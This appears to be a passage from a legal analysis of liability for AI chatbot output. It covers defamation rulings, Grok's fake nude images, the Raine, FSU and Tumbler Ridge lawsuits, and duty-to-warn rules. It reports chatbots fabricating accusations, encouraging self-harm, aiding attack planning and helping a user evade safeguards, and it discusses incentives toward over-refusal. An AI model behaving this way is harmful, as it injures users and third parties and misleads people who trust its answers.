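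Judge Anne Conway considered these arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about an app that lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to the characters for months, killed himself. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the characters' words. In May 2025 Conway agreed that it could rely on its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

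Conway left open whether chatbots have free-speech protection, though people sometimes cite the decision as a ruling that they have none. No higher court will settle the question in this case, because Character Technologies and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

### Walters, Starbuck and Wolf River

The first American defamation case over a chatbot to reach judgment involved a reader who was unusually hard to mislead. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that ChatGPT named the radio host Mark Walters as a man accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of any such thing. He sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge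 Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case at the start, but after the parties had exchanged evidence she ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out her three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. He had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, as the ABA Journal notes, and he had the real complaint to compare it with.
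- **Fault.** Walters did not show that OpenAI had been careless. As a public figure he also had to prove actual malice, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) describes as a still more demanding standard.
- **Damage.** Walters could not show that the statement had harmed him. Riehl never published it.

The first and third grounds depend heavily on Riehl, whereas the café owner has no court papers to check and may hire somebody else. The second ground matters more for future cases. According to AEI, a think tank, Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output was probably false. Since employees almost never see an output in advance, a public figure could rarely meet that test without first complaining to the company. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought Walters's case bogus but criticized parts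 of the opinion. He objected that judging care by industry standards raises expensive questions, such as which industry and whose standards, and noted that the opinion implies any effort to reduce false outputs rules out actual malice.

That implication would be too generous, because a company could spend millions on accuracy in general and still ignore a letter about one false claim that keeps appearing. Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, accuses Google of doing roughly this.

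Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He wrote to the company again in July and August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 outputs from the weeks that followed, all dated August to October 2025 according to the complaint, with false claims about sexual assaults, a former wife and a criminal record. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, however, reported a Google spokesperson's reply that the claims mostly concerned Bard errors the company had dealt with in 2023.

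In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements or properly alleged damage, and that nobody at Google acted with actual malice. It cited *Walters*, but Adams pointed out that Cason had evidence in that case about who saw which warnings, while she had none. Delaware law also doesn't require the recipient of a statement to have believed it.

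The ruling is a limited victory for Starbuck. At this stage in Delaware a claim only has to be possible, not probable, and some of what Adams accepted is very weak. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, along with an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. A chatbot usually has no access to other people's conversations or its own training, so these statements may also be false. The letters to Google's legal department are far better evidence, if they identified the false statements and reached someone who could have corrected them. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide whether Google was the speaker. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood and later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's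 *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may provide a better test. It sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results, falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to lost business from people who apparently believed the statement. It says that customers cancelled contracts after reading the summary, and it wants more than $100 million. If the court treats it as a private business and not a public figure, it will have to prove only that Google was careless. No court appears to have ruled on the merits yet.

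### The Munich judgment

A German court has gone further than any American one. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" saw an AI Overview that began "Yes" and described subscription traps and improper bills. Two related publishing companies asked the Munich Regional Court for an injunction, which it largely granted on 28 May in case 26 O 869/26. Google must not repeat the false claims and could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation.

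German courts had treated search engines as "indirect interferers", which are liable only if they fail to act after being told of an obvious violation. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the Munich court instead held Google directly liable because it considered the overview Google's own content. PPC Land, which covers the advertising industry, reports three grounds from the written judgment.

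The overview went beyond displaying links by summarising the results in its own words and under its own headings. It also contained claims found in none of its sources. The first article it cited, by a law firm, did not mention the publishers. The publishers could not have sued the websites, because the websites had never made the accusations. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, people would have no adequate remedy for false statements that take some work to disprove.

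The last two grounds are stronger than the first. If a newspaper falsely calls a publisher a fraud and an AI Overview accurately reports what the newspaper wrote, the overview is still in Google's own words. But the publisher can sue the newspaper, and Google has invented nothing. A later court could reasonably treat accurate summaries more leniently than invented claims without rejecting the judgment.

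Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court rejected this, relying on a German rule that makes newspaper publishers liable for a front-page statement that makes sense by itself, even if readers could have discovered the truth by looking further. The overview gave a complete answer and no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link. The same reasoning applies to *Walters*, where the warnings helped OpenAI, because a company can't easily sell instant answers while maintaining that no reasonable person would believe them. Henderson and colleagues expect this tension to grow as systems become more accurate, because their mistakes will surprise people more.

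Google also relied on a 2018 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. That decision spared search engines from checking pages in advance because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges replied that links already make the internet usable, so AI summaries are not essential. They also thought that Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone.

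The court rejected part of the publishers' request. It refused to ban a claim about a debt collection agency because they had not proved it false, and another statement because neither overview had made it. The order is preliminary and awards no damages. Google publicly contested the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*), and by July it had indicated that it would appeal (Becker and Hill, 2026, *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"*). No decision on an appeal appears to have followed.

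The Federal Court of Justice may take up the issue through another case first. Vetrugno notes that an appeal court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law in May and allowed an appeal to the federal court. In 2025 a Hamburg court had ruled against a chatbot's fabrication, and a Frankfurt court had accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false overview, although the overview in that case turned out not to be false.

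### Grok as a defective product

Defamation law fits a false report of a criminal conviction better than it fits a fake nude. Many of Grok's images appeared in public replies where anyone could see the user's request, so xAI could argue that nobody mistook them for real photographs. Several victims have therefore sued xAI on the theory that Grok is a defective product, arguing that it was unreasonably dangerous to release an image editor that would undress strangers on request. They also argue that xAI itself created the pictures, so Section 230 gives it no immunity. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, made both arguments in a New York lawsuit in January 2026.

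The claim about creation seems right. The user supplied a clothed photograph and a short instruction, and Grok added the nudity that makes the picture harmful. It would be hard to find a more material contribution under the Roommates.com standard.

The product theory is less certain. American courts have usually refused to apply product liability to the contents of publications. In a 1991 case, people who had become critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide lost their suit against its publisher. Under Conway's distinction in *Garcia*, the victims can avoid this problem by attacking the editor's design rather than any idea it expressed. An image editor is also more like a machine than a mushroom guide is. But xAI could reply that the harm still comes from what the picture shows, and it already makes a similar free-speech argument against Minnesota's nudification law.

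KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action against xAI by four people in a federal court in California, where the parties have so far argued mostly about where to hold the case. A woman from Ohio says Grok publicly posted at least six altered pictures of her within two days. In summer 2026 xAI asked Judge Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas, because X's terms of use require users to sue there, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. It says the three plaintiffs who use X accepted the terms by twice clicking a button marked "Got it". Their lawyers dispute that, and say one of them joined in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later changes.

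The fourth plaintiff, who apparently doesn't use X, alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child. Her position is closer to that of the classmate, who never agreed to anything with the company whose chatbot the student used. A company can use its terms to limit what its users may claim, but not what strangers may claim. Pitts has let the plaintiffs keep their names private. No court appears to have decided yet whether Grok is a product, or whether its pictures are xAI's own content under Section 230.

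### China's answer

China settled who is responsible by regulation, before courts had to decide. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, make anyone who provides such a service to the public responsible as a producer of online information content. A provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model through further training and report to the authorities. The Measures don't apply to a model that a company or university develops without offering it to the public in mainland China.

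The classmate's invented conviction would be unlawful content under Chinese rules, which forbid producers to defame people. But the same rules also forbid content that endangers national security or harms the nation's honour, and officials decide what that covers. A company that counts as the producer therefore has a strong reason to make its model refuse political questions. This probably helps explain why the two Chinese models refused questions in the Future of Free Speech's tests.

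Being the producer doesn't make a Chinese company automatically liable to everyone its chatbot misleads. In a case made public in January 2026, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the chatbot could not make a promise on the company's behalf, and that the company was liable only if it was at fault. Liang lost because the company had warned users and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy. A government can therefore treat a company as the speaker when regulating it and still require people who sue the company to prove it was at fault.

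### Before and after a complaint

If the company counts as the speaker, it has a reason to prevent false accusations before anyone complains. It may also have a reason to stop answering. Suppose a company earns 1 cent from each answer about a named person, one answer in 100,000 contains a false accusation, and each accusation costs the company $5,000 in damages. The expected cost per answer is

$$\frac{\$5{,}000}{100{,}000}=\$0.05.$$

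The company loses 4 cents on every answer, so it will refuse such questions unless it can reduce the error rate to below one in 500,000. It will refuse even if the average answer is worth 20 cents to the person asking, because the company doesn't receive that benefit. Henderson and colleagues expect some companies to respond by making models that say only nice things about people, which could hide the truth about a sexual predator. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, similarly predicts that the Munich judgment will lead cautious answer engines to stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. That is plausible, but it is too early to tell whether it has happened.

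The arithmetic overstates the pressure, though, because not every victim sues. Most outputs appear on one person's screen, so the victim may never see them. If only one victim in 20 finds out and wins damages, the expected cost falls to a quarter of a cent, and the company keeps answering even though some answers are wrong.

Notice and removal restricts lawful speech less at first, because the company has no duty to act until somebody complains. But the classmate can't complain about a conversation she doesn't know took place, and by the time she hears of it the job is gone. The procedure also suits chatbots badly, because a platform can delete a post, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there may be nothing to remove. The company may have to block the person's name instead, as with Brian Hood. As under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a cautious company would probably also give in to dishonest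 complaints, such as one from a man who denies a real conviction.

Notifying the company doesn't always work, even for people who discover the falsehood. The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February by post and by email. Google replied that it could not process the email and referred the publishers to an online form, which they completed. On 10 February a search still produced a similar summary, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Google might therefore well have lost this case under a notice rule too. The Munich court left open whether a duty that begins with notice would be enough for AI output.

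Henderson and colleagues propose something in between. They would not require proof of a state of mind, since a model has none, and would hold a company liable only if it had not designed the system using standard practices for preventing false statements. Those practices might include a procedure for dealing with persistent errors. This is more sensible than asking what an OpenAI employee knew about a sentence nobody had read, and it would remove most of the penalty for trying to improve a model. But it leaves the classmate without compensation when a careful company's chatbot falsely says she was convicted of a crime, and somebody would have to keep the list of standard practices up to date.

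The size of the penalty could also depend on whether the company had been told about the falsehood. Before a complaint, it would owe damages only for careless design. After a specific and well-supported complaint, it would owe more if the chatbot repeated the falsehood, because it would know what to test for. It could ask the model about the classmate a few hundred times in an afternoon, and make the chatbot quote court records or decline to answer when asked about her criminal history.

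## When a user goes on to hurt someone

If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for the classmate, the falsehood alone can injure them once somebody believes it. Violence also requires a user to decide to commit it, and that user is the obvious person to blame. But the user may be dead or penniless, and the company may have had some warning. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported that AI companies already faced more than 30 lawsuits over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT. Victims of a school shooting in Canada filed 30 more on 2 September 2026.

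### Crimes that depend on intent

Suppose a man who has lost his job tells a chatbot that his former manager deserves to be hurt and that he is on his way to the office. The chatbot agrees, praises his courage and urges him not to back down. He attacks the manager. If a friend had sent those messages, prosecutors could consider charging the friend with incitement or with helping to commit the crime. Because a chatbot sent them, it is hard to find anyone with the necessary intent.

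The American test for incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. A state may punish someone for advocating a crime only if the words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and are likely to produce it. Talk of attacking someone some day would not meet the test, but the man was angry and already on his way, so the attack was imminent and encouragement could well have led him to carry it out. However, "directed to" refers to what the speaker is trying to bring about, and the law does not recognise a model as trying to do anything. A court could not easily find that aim in the company either, because a company's intent is normally that of its employees, and no employee had read the conversation or wanted anyone attacked.

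The standard for threats is lower. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), about a man who had sent hundreds of messages to a singer he did not know, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. The chatbot's encouragement was not a threat, because it went to the attacker and the manager never saw it. If the attacker had asked for a menacing letter and sent it to the manager, he would have made the threat himself, whatever tool he used to write it.

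*Counterman* causes more difficulty when software contacts the victim directly. A debt collector might use an AI agent to chase overdue accounts, and the agent might tell a debtor that somebody will come round and hurt him. The debtor would be terrified, but nobody at the firm would have known about the message. The firm would be reckless only if it had done something like let the agent carry on after its managers had seen similar messages.

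Helping with a crime is an offence too, but the helper must generally know about the crime and want it to succeed. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a civil claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued social media companies for aiding it. The companies knew the group's supporters used their services, but the Court held that this did not amount to conscious participation in the attack. A chatbot may give more help than a social network, since it composes an answer for one person's plan, but the company's employees may know even less about what that person intends. A federal appeals court ruled the other way in a rare 1997 case, allowing relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to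 use the book, and an AI company is unlikely to make a similar concession.

The intent requirement exists partly to protect human speakers, such as an angry politician or a novelist with a persuasive villain. That reason is weaker when no human chose the words. But if legislators dropped the requirement for chatbots, a company could be guilty of a crime because of one unlucky answer among billions. In a civil case, a court can instead consider whether the company was careless.

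### What a civil claim has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the injured manager would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused his injury.

Duty is often the hardest part. People generally have a duty to take reasonable care not to endanger others, but they generally have no duty to protect strangers from dangers that somebody else creates. The manager would therefore argue that the chatbot made the attack more likely, while the company would argue that it had merely failed to stop a criminal. Breach depends on what a careful company would have done, such as training the model to end the conversation or having an employee review it.

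For causation, the manager must show that the attack probably would not have happened without the company's carelessness. The connection must also be close enough for liability to be fair, and the company would argue that the man's own crime broke the chain of causation. Courts often accept this defence when nobody could have foreseen the crime, but are much less willing to do so when the likelihood of a crime is the reason for taking care. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can't escape liability for a burglary by arguing that the burglar chose to commit it.

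A company can also be liable for what a listener does in response to its words. In 1975 California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station that had offered prizes to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The station could foresee that some listeners would drive dangerously, even though it had not told anyone to do so.

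The lawsuits against AI companies combine three theories, which need different evidence.

| Theory | What the company allegedly did wrong | What the victim has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output | The chatbot's answers encouraged or helped the user | The answers contributed to the act | Free-speech limits, and facts available elsewhere |
| Defective design | It built a product that was likely to have such conversations | A safer design was feasible and would probably have prevented the injury | A court may not treat a chatbot as a product |
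| Failure to act on knowledge | It learned of a danger and did too little | It had a duty to act, and acting would probably have worked | The law rarely requires anyone to protect strangers |

The claim about bad output is the most intuitive, but it may be the weakest in an American court. If chatbot output is protected speech, a question the judge in *Garcia* left open, the company will argue that *Brandenburg* applies to damages as well as criminal penalties. If the court agreed, the manager would lose unless he could prove that somebody meant to incite the attack.

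A design claim avoids some of that difficulty because it concerns the product's general behaviour. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), plaintiffs have made this claim about GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in many of the cases. They allege that it was less safe than ordinary consumers expect and that its risks outweighed its benefits, because OpenAI could have used safer designs. Their examples include ending conversations about self-harm and directing users in crisis to proper help. A jury can consider such alternatives without deciding whether any particular output was unlawful.

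### Raine and the self-harm cases

The leading self-harm case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT cut him off from his family and became his "suicide coach". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company.

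In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused a teenager's death by suicide. It argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had "misused" the product, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

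The argument about his earlier suicidal thoughts is serious, because his parents have to show that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had been safer. The hundred referrals show that the model responded to signs of danger, but they also raise the question of why the conversations continued for months. "Misuse" is a weak answer when the user is a distressed teenager, because the safeguards were meant to protect people like him.

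Courts once tended to treat suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, but they have made exceptions. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. If a person's words can legally cause a suicide, it is hard to see why a chatbot's never could. *Raine* might have resolved how far that reasoning goes, but it appears to have produced no trial verdict or ruling on the merits by early December 2026.

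One federal decision helps separate self-harm from violence against others. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his belief that people were conspiring to kill him. The two estates sued separately. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit over Soelberg's death because the state courts were hearing a similar one. He refused, and Courthouse News reports that he accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* explains his view that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

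That distinction will matter less as time passes. A company might plausibly have been surprised by the first murder after such conversations, but it can hardly claim to be surprised by one in 2027.

### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with murder. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Martin reported in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that she sued after state authorities said ChatGPT had given the gunman practical information for the attack and told him what would attract media attention. Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August.

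OpenAI denied wrongdoing. A spokesperson said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*. The company then asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. Joshi answered that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

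The defence that the facts were public is fairly strong against a claim about any single answer. A librarian who answers one question about a building's busiest hours has done nothing careless. The defence is weaker if one conversation contained a series of questions that together revealed a plan, because collecting the answers in one place is itself a form of help. The outcome may depend on how the questions were spread out and whether the gunman hid their purpose. If he hid it, Joshi would do better to argue that a reasonably designed system would have detected the pattern.

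The main difference between this case and the one in Canada is that no published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI had read these conversations before the shooting. The third theory, failure to act on knowledge, therefore has little factual support here.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

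OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. One complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". Employees discussed whether to tell the police and decided not to. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

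The plaintiffs' most serious allegations concern that decision. They say OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. Bond reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this, saying that the head of that team was not involved and that public relations played no part. No court has tested either account.

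Families of seven victims sued in April, and other people who were at the school filed the 30 complaints in September. The provincial government then sued on 21 September, claiming that a single phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The victims accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Negligence is much the stronger claim, because OpenAI closed the shooter's account, which is hard to reconcile with wanting her crime to succeed.

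OpenAI has tried to end the American lawsuits in two ways. One was to argue, in September, that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes a filing in which the company says the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. This argument concerns where to hold the trial, but it also suggests a possible defence on causation, because each of those institutions might have stopped the shooter.

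OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had no legal duty to report her. It filed the motion some weeks before a largely unredacted version became public on 7 December, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises the company's account of the conversations. OpenAI counts more than 1,800 times that the chatbot refused her requests and more than 500 times that it urged her to seek professional help. After a series of more cautious answers in autumn 2025, she complained about the new version and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

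These figures help OpenAI less than they seem to. The number of refusals means little without the number of harmful requests that ChatGPT answered, and *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT sometimes helped her, including with avoiding its own safeguards. Triggering 1,800 refusals is also very unusual, so the figure supports the plaintiffs' claim that the company could have noticed her second account. The fall in her use is better evidence for OpenAI, because it suggests that the later safeguards worked and that another company's product might have taken ChatGPT's place.

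The main order so far came on 3 December, when Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the chat logs wholesale and allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing guidance on making weapons. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. She has not decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty, and there appears to be no ruling yet on where the cases will be heard.

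### Whether a company must warn, as a therapist must

The plaintiffs' best precedent is a 1976 California Supreme Court ruling about a therapist. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. The court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim or the police. It said that patient confidentiality must give way when the public is in danger.

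OpenAI told the court that it has no such duty, and there are good reasons to distinguish it from a therapist. A therapist accepts a limited number of patients, is trained to assess them and usually sees them in person. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom it knows only as an email address, and many of those who describe violence are writing fiction. But the plaintiffs can point out that OpenAI has a complete written record, which a therapist lacks. More importantly, they don't have to prove that OpenAI should have found one dangerous person among all its users, because it did find her. If the investigators did judge her a credible threat, OpenAI's position was much closer to a therapist's.

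The plaintiffs still face a difficulty under *Tarasoff* if the victims could not be identified in advance. In 1980 the same court found no duty to warn when a county released a young offender who had said he would kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and who did so within a day. The judges thought a general warning to the neighbourhood would do little good. Under a later California statute, therapists are liable for failing to protect others only when there was a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. OpenAI can use this limit unless Van Rootselaar's conversations in June 2025 pointed to particular people or to her school. The plaintiffs can reply that calling the police is useful even when nobody knows who the victims will be.

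Canadian law might apply instead, and it is less settled. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1999 that professionals may break confidentiality to prevent serious violence, but it did not decide whether they must.

The plaintiffs might also rely on the older rule that anyone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it carefully. OpenAI monitors conversations, employs investigators and has said publicly that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks. But the plaintiffs would usually have to prove that the defendant made the danger worse or that people relied on its protection. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge is likely to have relied on OpenAI's investigators, and a ban doesn't obviously make an attack more likely.

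Even if OpenAI had a duty, causation would be hard to prove. The plaintiffs would have to show that a call to the police would probably have prevented an attack eight months later. This all-or-nothing standard is hard on victims and does little to deter carelessness. If warnings would prevent one such attack in three, any given warning would probably have failed, so no victim could prove causation. A company that never warned anyone would then pay nothing for the attacks it could have prevented.

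### False alarms and the incentive not to look

A broad duty to warn would send the police to a great many innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning a deadly attack. Its software flags 80% of those 50 and only 0.01% of everyone else:

$$0.8 \times 50 = 40 \qquad\qquad 0.0001 \times 499{,}999{,}950 \approx 50{,}000.$$

If the company reported every flag, the police would receive about 1,250 false alarms for each real one. If trained employees reviewed the flags first, dismissing 99% of the false ones and keeping 90% of the real ones, the police would receive about 500 false alarms and 36 real ones, or 14 to one. The police might manage that workload, and finding somebody planning to kill on one visit in 15 would be remarkable. But the example assumes very good reviewers, and a false alarm can itself be dangerous, since armed officers sent to the home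 of a person in a mental-health crisis sometimes kill that person. In some countries, the police would also welcome reports about citizens who sound angry with the government.

The threat of being reported may also stop people from seeking help. Therapists made this objection to *Tarasoff*, and there is some evidence for it. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped disclosing violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. One study of this kind can't prove the point, and a chatbot's ability to talk people out of violence is far less certain than a therapist's. Still, a lonely user who confesses a violent fantasy may be better off with a calm reply and a helpline number than with a visit from the police.

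Privacy law is less of an obstacle to reporting than companies sometimes suggest. Even if the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, it has an exception that allows, but does not require, a provider to tell American authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

The hardest problem with a duty based on knowledge is that it gives companies a reason to avoid learning about threats. OpenAI is in more legal trouble over Tumbler Ridge than it would be if it had never reviewed the account. A rival that kept no records and employed no investigators would have had nothing to report. American law on child abuse images already has this weakness, since online services must report the images they know about but don't have to search for them. Many large services search anyway, partly to protect their reputations, but chatbot companies might not do the same.

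A workable rule would therefore combine a modest duty to detect threats with a narrow duty to report them. It could require a large hosted service to run reasonable detection for threats to life and have trained people review the most serious cases. The service would have to tell the police when a reviewer concluded that a user probably meant to kill or seriously injure someone. The attack need not be imminent, since otherwise a company could be excused for not reporting a person who was still eight months from acting. In California, a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police has met the duty, even if the warning fails. A company could have the same protection, along with immunity for honest mistakes, whether it reported a harmless user or failed to report a dangerous one. Its reviewers would then have no reason to report people who were only writing crime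 novels.

The duty should not extend to the student who wanted a degrading picture of a classmate. The company can refuse the request and suspend the account, but if it also had to notify the college about every cruel prompt, it would be supervising people's private thoughts. The duty also could not cover an open-weight model running on a laptop, because its developer never sees the conversations.

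### Florida's proposed penalties

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for criminal penalties, not only damages, for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). The penalties would cover companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings (WUWF, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*). These companies could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their activity in the state.

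The test of practical control is sensible because it would aim the law at companies that can change the product. It should spare most small firms that rent a model, and probably also the publisher of an open-weight model that somebody else has altered. An outside monitor with access to the company's records could be more useful than a fine, since the monitor could check whether the company had fixed the fault.

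But the proposal faces the same problem of intent. If "abetting" keeps its usual meaning, prosecutors will need an employee who knew about the crime and wanted to help, and they will hardly ever find one. If it means only that a chatbot's answer was useful to a criminal, a company could be guilty because its chatbot gave a robber directions to a bank. Companies would then have a strong reason to refuse questions about medicines, locks, chemistry and much else. Legislators could instead punish recklessness by executives, such as leaving a chatbot unchanged despite strong evidence that it repeatedly helped people plan violence. That would be difficult to prove, which is appropriate for a criminal case against a company.

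Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting without waiting for the legislature. In June, Florida became the first state to sue the company, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while failing to warn users of its dangers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued on 14 October, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta.

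In late September Uthmeier also asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures, according to Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. OpenAI released new models in November, so no halt had taken effect by then. The request turns a lawsuit about harm to users into a demand for control over models, though no statute defines which models are dangerous or when development may resume. It also fits the injury poorly, because the conversations before the Florida State University shooting took place on models that already existed. A ban on new models would leave those in use and delay any safer replacement.

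## How to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users

Florida's attorney general has concentrated on one company, but several parties could usually have prevented a harmful output. The developer could have trained the model better, the firm selling the chatbot could have added a filter, and the user could have checked the answer or not posted it. Economists have studied such problems for decades, mostly for factories, cars and medicines. They try to minimize the combined cost of harm and precautions, so they reject any precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. This approach leaves out fairness, since a rule can keep total costs low without compensating the victim.

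### Four tests for choosing liability or regulation

The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, proposed four tests for choosing between liability after the harm and safety regulation before it:

- If companies know more than the regulator about a risk and the cost of reducing it, liability works better, because it lets them choose their own precautions.
- If companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, regulation works better, because of the judgment-proof problem described earlier.
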